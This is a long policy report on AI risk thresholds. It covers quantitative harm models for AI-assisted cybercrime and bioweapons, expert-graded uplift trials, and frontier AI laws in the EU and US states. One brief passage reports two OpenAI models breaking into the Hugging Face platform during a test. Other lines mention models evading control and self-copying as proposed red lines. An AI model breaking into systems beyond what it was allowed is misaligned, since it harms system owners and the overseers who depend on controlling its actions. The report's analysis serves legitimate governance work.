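A company that has set a risk tolerance needs a risk estimate to compare with it, and a test score is not a risk estimate. Researchers have recently tried to convert scores into risk estimates by estimating how many attacks a model would add, how many would succeed and how much damage each would do. The approach borrows nuclear engineers' method of analyzing chains of smaller failures, which Jackson and colleagues trace to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

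### The method and an invented case

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for estimating harm from AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Most of them work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded companies' safety frameworks. Analysts first choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Hacking alone gave 560 combinations, so they keep the ones that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. They break each scenario into stages and estimate, mostly from past incidents, how much harm it causes without AI. For each quantity in that estimate, they pick a benchmark and ask experts how the quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score. A simulation then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible values for total harm.

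The underlying formula is simple:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Here is an invented case, in which criminals try to extort companies by locking their computers:

| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of spreading through it, once in | 10% | 16% |
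| Chance of getting paid, once spread | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $300 million |

The model adds $200 million a year. An attack fails if any stage fails, so its chance of success is the product of the three stages' chances of success.

The added harm also depends on who can use the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accounts for this by multiplying the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's online service. If the factor is 2 for a model that anyone can download and modify, releasing the invented model that way adds $400 million a year in harm. If strict customer vetting lowers the factor to 0.01, the model adds $2 million. Someone with a stated tolerance for harm still has to decide whether $2 million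 a year is acceptable.

### An estimate for cybercrime

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the formula to Claude Mythos Preview. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this damage among ten kinds of attack and estimates how many extra attacks the model would cause and how often they would succeed.

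| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the online service | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion | $0.63 billion |
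| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these totals with the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The comparison is rough because that threshold applies to a single incident, while most of the estimated harm comes from many small ones. The estimated harm from public access exceeds $1 billion on all three baselines. The estimate for vetted customers stays below it, but only because of exposure factors that the researchers chose without a source. If the true factors are a little over three times as large, the harm from vetted access also exceeds $1 billion. The researchers therefore treat the result as a target for auditors, who would have to confirm that vetting and monitoring cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

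The $67.9 billion figure depends little on what Mythos Preview can do. The main test was a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. But the calculation uses this success rate only for two kinds of attack on large companies. Almost all the rest of the total comes from cheap, frequent crimes such as phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money), for which the researchers assumed the same increase whatever the test result.

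| Complete attacks in the test | Added harm per year with public access |
|---|---|
| 0 out of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 out of 10 | $55.9 billion |
| 6 out of 10 | $67.9 billion |

On these assumptions, even a model that failed every run would exceed the yardstick by a factor of about fifty. Every model would then need safeguards, so a company couldn't use the calculation to decide which of its models need them.

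Other assumptions matter at least as much. The researchers also estimated the success rate of attacks on large companies by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage, and got 8.4%, compared with 60% from the simulated network. They report this sevenfold gap as an open problem and use the higher figure. Using the lower one would reduce these attacks' contribution to expected harm from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

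They also count only the extra attacks, which assumes that existing attackers got no better. In the invented case, this would mean counting the 500 new attempts, worth $100 million, and ignoring the improvement in the other 1,000. If existing attackers reached the same success rates as new ones in the six most common kinds of attack, the published inputs would give about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If that prevented three quarters of the added phishing and similar crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

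The trigger the researchers propose for hacking doesn't use the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. To prevent one lucky run from activating the trigger, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't work, because with the interval they chose, even one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at 0.25%, and any success puts it above zero. Requiring two or three successes would be simpler and would do what they intended. Either way, the trigger is a benchmark threshold, and the harm estimate is a reason to take it seriously.

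### Why biology has no number yet

The same researchers tried the formula on biological weapons and stopped before reaching a total. Cybercrime leaves records of breaches, ransom payments and software flaws, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has a usable figure for the number of attempts, their chance of success or the harm from each one. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no incidents to check their estimates against.

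The researchers identified which estimates are missing. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI models have helped most with the stages that depend on information rather than on materials or laboratory skill. This help may add little to an attacker's overall chance of success, which is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of delivering the result. The overall chance is 0.1%. Perfect help with planning would only double it to 0.2%, whereas raising the laboratory chance to 20% would increase it to 1%.

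A useful test would therefore have to measure help with the practical stages. The researchers found none that covered the whole process, was accepted across companies and still separated strong models from weak ones. The closest were Anthropic's plan-writing trials. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 improved scores by a factor of 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning signal. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Both results could be noise, because the samples were small and no confidence intervals were given.

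The practical obstacles may not last, since laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are weakening them. They may also be lower than they look if an attacker can try more than one route. If two independent routes through a stage each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

For now the researchers only describe a future trigger. It would apply when simulations based on expert estimates show that a model at least doubles the chance of a successful attack, with the gain coming from the practical stages. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working to collect those estimates.

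### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack can give the wrong answer when success at those stages has a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill. Suppose half of all attackers can break into a network and half can spread through one. Multiplying gives 25% who can do both, which is correct if the two abilities are unrelated, but the figure is 50% if the same skilled half can do both.

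A Bayesian network can keep track of such links. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. New evidence about one quantity updates the probabilities of the others connected to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks to build cyber thresholds, with evidence from benchmarks, expert attempts to misuse a model and reports of real attacks.

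Its case study is phishing. The researchers divide the effect of AI into more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, and they include countermeasures that also use AI. The following example uses invented numbers to show how part of such a network could work. Analysts think there is a 40% chance that a model can personalise messages well enough to raise the share of people who fall for them from 4% to 8%. The expected share is then 5.6%. The model now passes a test that 80% of models with this ability pass, along with 20% of those without it. The chance that it has the ability rises to 73%, and the expected share of victims rises to 6.9%. Estimates that depend on this share, such as yearly losses, rise too.

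The output is a risk estimate that analysts can keep updating. The Berkeley researchers deliberately don't say what level of risk is intolerable, but they want thresholds to be quantitative so that companies can see when they are approaching one.

Jackson and colleagues point out that Bayesian networks become hard to compute as they grow, and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for them. SaferAI also combines its estimates in a Bayesian network but leaves out many of the links. For example, its number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Adding that link would make the network more realistic, but someone would have to estimate its strength.

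### Grading attack plans

Another way to get the probabilities is to have people work with the model and ask experts to grade the results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that Amazon had not yet released, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

Researchers recruited 527 non-experts and asked them to write attack plans. Most of the plans were meant to harm at least 100 people, but in the nuclear scenario the goal was to obtain and smuggle material. Some participants had the model from the start, others had only the internet, and a third group planned with the internet on the first day and improved their plans with the model on the second. Technical specialists and experts on terrorism and organised crime graded the plans without knowing which ones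 the model had helped with.

The model had to meet several criteria at once before the researchers would conclude that it gave dangerous help. The main one, material uplift, required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The model also had to give expert-level instruction, which it did in all four fields. The last criterion was that plans made with the model should have a high enough chance of success, judged against the record of past plots:

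| Field | Material uplift? | Chance of delivering the weapon (cut-off) | Chance of mass casualties (cut-off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological results met every criterion. Amazon then trained the model to resist the kinds of request involved and updated its filters. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the cut-offs. The criteria therefore worked as a trigger for safety measures.

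The cut-offs are odd, though, because the researchers took them from the share of past plots that succeeded, so a field in which attackers have usually failed gets a lower cut-off. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 (55%) led to the use of a weapon, but only 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%) did. The chemical plans, with an 11% chance of delivery, fell far below their own cut-off but would have exceeded the radiological one. Comparing plans with the historical record is meaningful, but a plan that beats the record doesn't show that the risk is too high.

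The graders also disagreed. For the biological plans, technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and operational experts put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which makes sense if each group mainly notices the obstacles in its own field, since an attacker has to overcome both kinds. But the average of the two figures, about 11%, would have exceeded the 4% cut-off.

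The chemical figures allow a rough check against real events. The technical experts gave an 11% chance both to delivering the weapon and to causing mass casualties, which implies that nearly every delivered weapon would cause them. The operational experts gave 23% and 19%, which implies that about four in five would. Of the 214 recorded attacks in which someone used a chemical weapon, only 11 (about 5%) caused 100 or more casualties. Some of the difference is reasonable because the plans targeted a crowd at a public event, but it still suggests that the experts may overestimate how well attacks go once they have begun.

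### How experts turn a score into a probability

Experts have a harder task in SaferAI's approach, because they have to imagine what criminals could do with a model they know only by its score. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to nine hacking scenarios, using the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench's tasks are based on 40 real software vulnerabilities.

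An expert looks at one task from a benchmark and assumes it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. The expert then estimates, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to succeed in developing a certain kind of malware. The estimate includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons in a workshop led by skilled forecasters, and then answer again.

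The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The single scenario they covered, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack, and this disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. Errors compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if four estimates are each double the true value, the product is 16 times too high. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult.

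The experts' stated uncertainty was also an unreliable guide. An expert whose answers are far from everyone else's should presumably give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08.

Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five fictional cybersecurity experts and produce estimates for the other eight scenarios. A human expert reviewed the estimates for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the model's estimates with those of human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large as the model's.

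The AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers think the reductions were also partly an artefact, because the model gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. They call all the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

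The link from score to probability also goes out of date. The best model in the study solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rejects the benchmark as saturated. Weak elicitation also makes all estimates based on scores too low at the same time, and Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other source of uncertainty once analysts include it.

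None of these studies checks its estimates of AI's effect against later attacks. SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice mistakes in the figures for a world without AI. It secretly falsified 3 of 12 probabilities, and the cybersecurity expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but the test involved only one expert and didn't cover the AI estimates.

They plan to register predictions before experiments on how much AI helps hackers. In one scenario, they already make a testable prediction that criminal groups should carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, locking victims' files and threatening to publish them, once AI saturates BountyBench. A rise would be hard to attribute to AI, since models and criminals' habits change at the same time. The lack of a rise wouldn't rule out an effect either, because double extortion could become rarer even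 while AI makes criminals more effective. The Cl0p ransomware group, for instance, increasingly steals data without locking it.

### The case for publishing guesses

The main defence of these estimates is that they put guesses in writing, where people can correct them, whereas the guesses behind a benchmark threshold or a phrase like "meaningful uplift" stay hidden. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, the people who built it have to explain why.

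*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists its inputs in a table, so readers can see that its total leaves out the improvement in existing attackers, and can recalculate it. A reader who thinks the phishing estimate is too high can change it and check whether the conclusion about public access still holds.

But much of the evidence needed for these corrections is secret. Criminals don't publish their failures, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and only the developers know how often banned users get past their checks. There have also been hardly any biological attacks to learn from. The $67.9 billion figure looks more precise than it is, because the researchers gave a single value and postponed the simulations that would have produced a range.

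For now, the estimates are more useful for deciding what to measure next. In biology, a trial of the practical stages could change the result, while another test of knowledge would add little. In cybersecurity, the most valuable evidence may be an audit of how many criminals get through a developer's vetting, because the estimates for public and vetted access differ by more than $67 billion a year. The estimates for a model that always fails the hacking test and one that usually passes differ by $18 billion.

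## What do laws and official codes require?

An estimate of expected harm, such as $67.9 billion a year, can guide a decision only after someone has chosen how much harm is too much. Legislators could make that choice for every developer, but so far they have left it to the companies. None of the frontier AI laws in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, or a benchmark score that triggers safeguards. These laws require the largest developers to have their own rules, and differ mainly in what the rules must contain and who checks them.

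### Risk tiers in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale dangers, which it calls systemic risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This compute threshold only determines which models the rules cover, and it may soon cover too many. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies and warn that hundreds of models may exceed the threshold within a few years.

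The code describes one way to comply with the Act. Companies may choose another, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Under the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company divides each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company must also explain how its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Tiers are compulsory for four risks, which *The EU Code of Practice* lists as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

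A European tier is therefore a capability threshold tied to the safeguards a company needs once a model reaches it. The tier must also be measurable, but that doesn't have to mean a test score. In a template METR published for companies, based on a draft of the code, the example tier for hacking describes autonomous cyberattacks in words. METR had not checked the template for legal compliance, so this is only one reading of the requirement.

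Benchmark scores have a formal role in granting exemptions. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a company can skip outside evaluation if it shows that a new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, and benchmark scores help to show this. Using benchmarks this way is riskier than using them as an early warning, because a misleadingly low score leads to less testing.

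The company must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but may do so in words. Samwald and colleagues give "moderate" and "probability: unlikely" as acceptable examples. The company therefore has to decide how much risk it will accept, but doesn't have to express it as a number.

A company must also add a safety margin, to allow for a model that improves after testing, testers who failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people bypass. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose two companies each run a laboratory trial in which 24% of novices succeed with the model's help. The first sets its tier at 30% and the second at 60%, and both subtract a margin of 10 percentage points. The first company must act because 24% is above its limit of 20%, while the second can carry on because its limit is 50%. Both companies have a measurable tier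 and a margin, so the only remaining check is whether the second can justify its 60% tier to the regulator.

A company that follows the code may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model. On paper this is firmer than Anthropic's policy, which no longer contains a general promise to pause, although under the code each company still judges its own models' risks.

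Under the code, companies may update their frameworks as long as they record how and why. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, is therefore too optimistic when it argues that fixing the tiers in advance stops companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, when the code did not yet exist. The code would have required Anthropic to explain the change but would not have forbidden it.

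The code also exempts companies from its security requirements for any model that is less capable than one anybody can download. As downloadable models improve, the exemption extends to more capable models, regardless of how dangerous the downloadable ones become.

### How the EU enforces its rules

The companies' obligations began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

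Under the code, a company sends the Commission's AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report argues in detail that the risks are acceptable and gives the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. It includes all test results relevant to the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office also receives the company's framework without redactions, so it can check reasoning that the public may never see. This would help with the kind of secrecy that surrounded METR's review of Anthropic.

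It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people to enforce the EU AI Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

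The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests are the mildest of its powers. The real test of the European approach will come if the AI Office tells a company that the company's tiers are clear and it has followed them, but they still allow too much risk.

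### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require them to be measurable.

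The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no number for its probability, so the analysts in the virology example, whose ceiling was 20 in a million, could not use the law to determine whether 50 in a million is "material".

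The definition excludes information that is already public in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This is close to using a fixed baseline of a world without AI. A company can't excuse its model's answers because a rival's model gives the same ones, so this part of the law is stricter than many companies' own rules on marginal risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor's amendments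 removed the ban. "Unreasonable" is also vague, but the ban would have let the state object to a release even when a company had followed its own framework.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which begin in 2028, should make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but an auditor may have nothing to report if the company has faithfully followed a lax rule.

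### Proposals in Washington

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None of the proposals is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government evaluations and power to block models | No binding federal safety standards |
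| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

If companies needed approval before releasing a model, an official, rather than the company, would decide how much risk is acceptable. The official would have to decide case by case or publish a standard.

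The power to limit the pace of progress would be the first such power in these instruments, but using it would require a way to measure that pace. Existing measures disagree so much about the recent acceleration that the choice of measure could matter more than the limit. The 18-month delay is also long for this field. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period. Models that can now do tasks that take a person a working week would then be able to do tasks that take about 32 weeks.

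The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. The blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a scheme under a June executive order that lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The scheme includes a classified threshold, so outsiders can't check what it is or whether a model has crossed it.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. On standards,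 they agreed only to meet regularly to establish them. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company is monitoring whether its models can help with biological weapons, but the accord sets no level of help at which the company must act.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The board could set shared limits, but the accord does not require it to.

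### International declarations

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed seven weeks before that deadline, contains no prohibitions. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

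In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed red lines that show what prohibitions might look like. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* reproduces them. For example, the scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, or to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

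A ban on the first ability would probably have kept OpenAI from releasing Astra, whatever its safeguards. A prohibition also removes the need to choose a tolerance, since no model with that ability is allowed. But its wording can still require judgment. Another proposed line forbids systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and someone would have to choose a baseline and decide what counts as substantial.

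### What experts told the 2024 survey

The survey, by researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, is the most detailed evidence on which thresholds experts prefer. In autumn 2024 they invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished. The participants came from academia, government, business and civil society in roughly similar numbers, and nearly half lived in the United States or Britain.

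They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so an average of 1 means "somewhat agree":

| Type of threshold | Support for having it | A use that participants supported |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 1.13 | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards (1.21) |
| Risk threshold | 1.07 | Informing decisions about release (1.22) |
| Red line, meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 | Shutting down a system already in use (1.07) |
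| Training compute threshold | 0.28 | Choosing which systems need closer scrutiny (0.68) |

The first three are so close that the order means little. Participants wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes, but they were much less sure about applying risk thresholds mechanically. A ban on releasing any system that exceeds a risk threshold got an average rating of 0, mainly because participants did not trust current methods of estimating risk. They preferred a closer look at the system before release (1.49).

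The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest in the survey, at 1.56. The statement that thresholds should be expressed as numbers scored only 0.62, and almost a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed with it. These answers are in some tension, because numbers are usually the easiest thresholds for outsiders to verify. The survey had no separate category for benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how participants would have rated a rule like xAI's.

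The results are suggestive at best. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The answers also predate the European code, the three state laws and two years of experience with companies' frameworks.

### Who should choose the tolerance?

Participants firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They favoured panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). The EU consulted most of these groups when it drew up its code, but the code still lets each company set its own risk tolerance.

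The best argument for letting companies choose is that they know their models and can react quickly. Anthropic revised its framework several times in 2026, while the experts behind the European code suggested reviewing it about every two years. A benchmark score written into law could become obsolete long before the legislature updated it.

This is a good argument against fixing tests in law, but a weaker one against fixing an acceptable level of risk. The acceptable probability of a disaster with 1,000 deaths doesn't depend on which models have been released, and American aviation has kept the same limit since 1988. A public body could therefore set that probability and let companies work out which capabilities would exceed it, with auditors checking their reasoning. Survey participants were neutral (−0.03) on a similar arrangement, in which governments set outer bounds and companies set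 individual thresholds. Private-sector participants, of whom only about 25 completed the survey, were also neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which other participants supported.

The case for a public choice is mostly about incentives. One of participants' strongest points of agreement was that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54), and they worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). A public tolerance would address the first problem but not the second, because a company could still underestimate the risk it compares with the official figure. An independent party would also have to check the company's estimate.

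Governments also have biases. A government that wants to win a technological race may choose a high risk tolerance or refuse to choose one, and Trump has told AI companies to police themselves. Companies may also treat everything below a public limit as permitted. The middle band in British nuclear regulation guards against this, and survey participants supported the same idea for AI (0.90).

### Does enforcing a company's own rule reward vagueness?

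California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also makes precise promises riskier to make, and a company that promises little can still comply fully. The state could prove a breach of a numerical limit, such as xAI's old limit on dishonesty, by comparing two published numbers. If a company instead promises safeguards against "meaningful" help, the state has to argue about what "meaningful" means.

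xAI replaced its limit with an overall judgment in June 2026, six months after California's law took effect. The timing fits the incentive, but xAI was also adapting its framework to European vocabulary, and there is no direct evidence that fear of a fine played a part.

California's $1 million fine is probably too small to change much by itself. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.005% of that revenue, and the embarrassment of a public violation would matter more. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, which is a serious reason to avoid making promises it might break. Larger penalties therefore increase the need for rules about what a framework must contain.

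The European requirement for measurable tiers reduces the incentive to write a vague framework, because a company can't escape a fine by writing a threshold that nobody could test. But a company could still set a measurable tier so high that no model will reach it soon. Regulators could compare companies' tiers and question the most lenient, and auditors in Illinois could report when a rule is too vague to audit. A law could also set a minimum that applies whatever a company's framework contains, as New York's abandoned ban would have done. A company would then gain less from a vague framework, because it could break the law without breaking its own rule.
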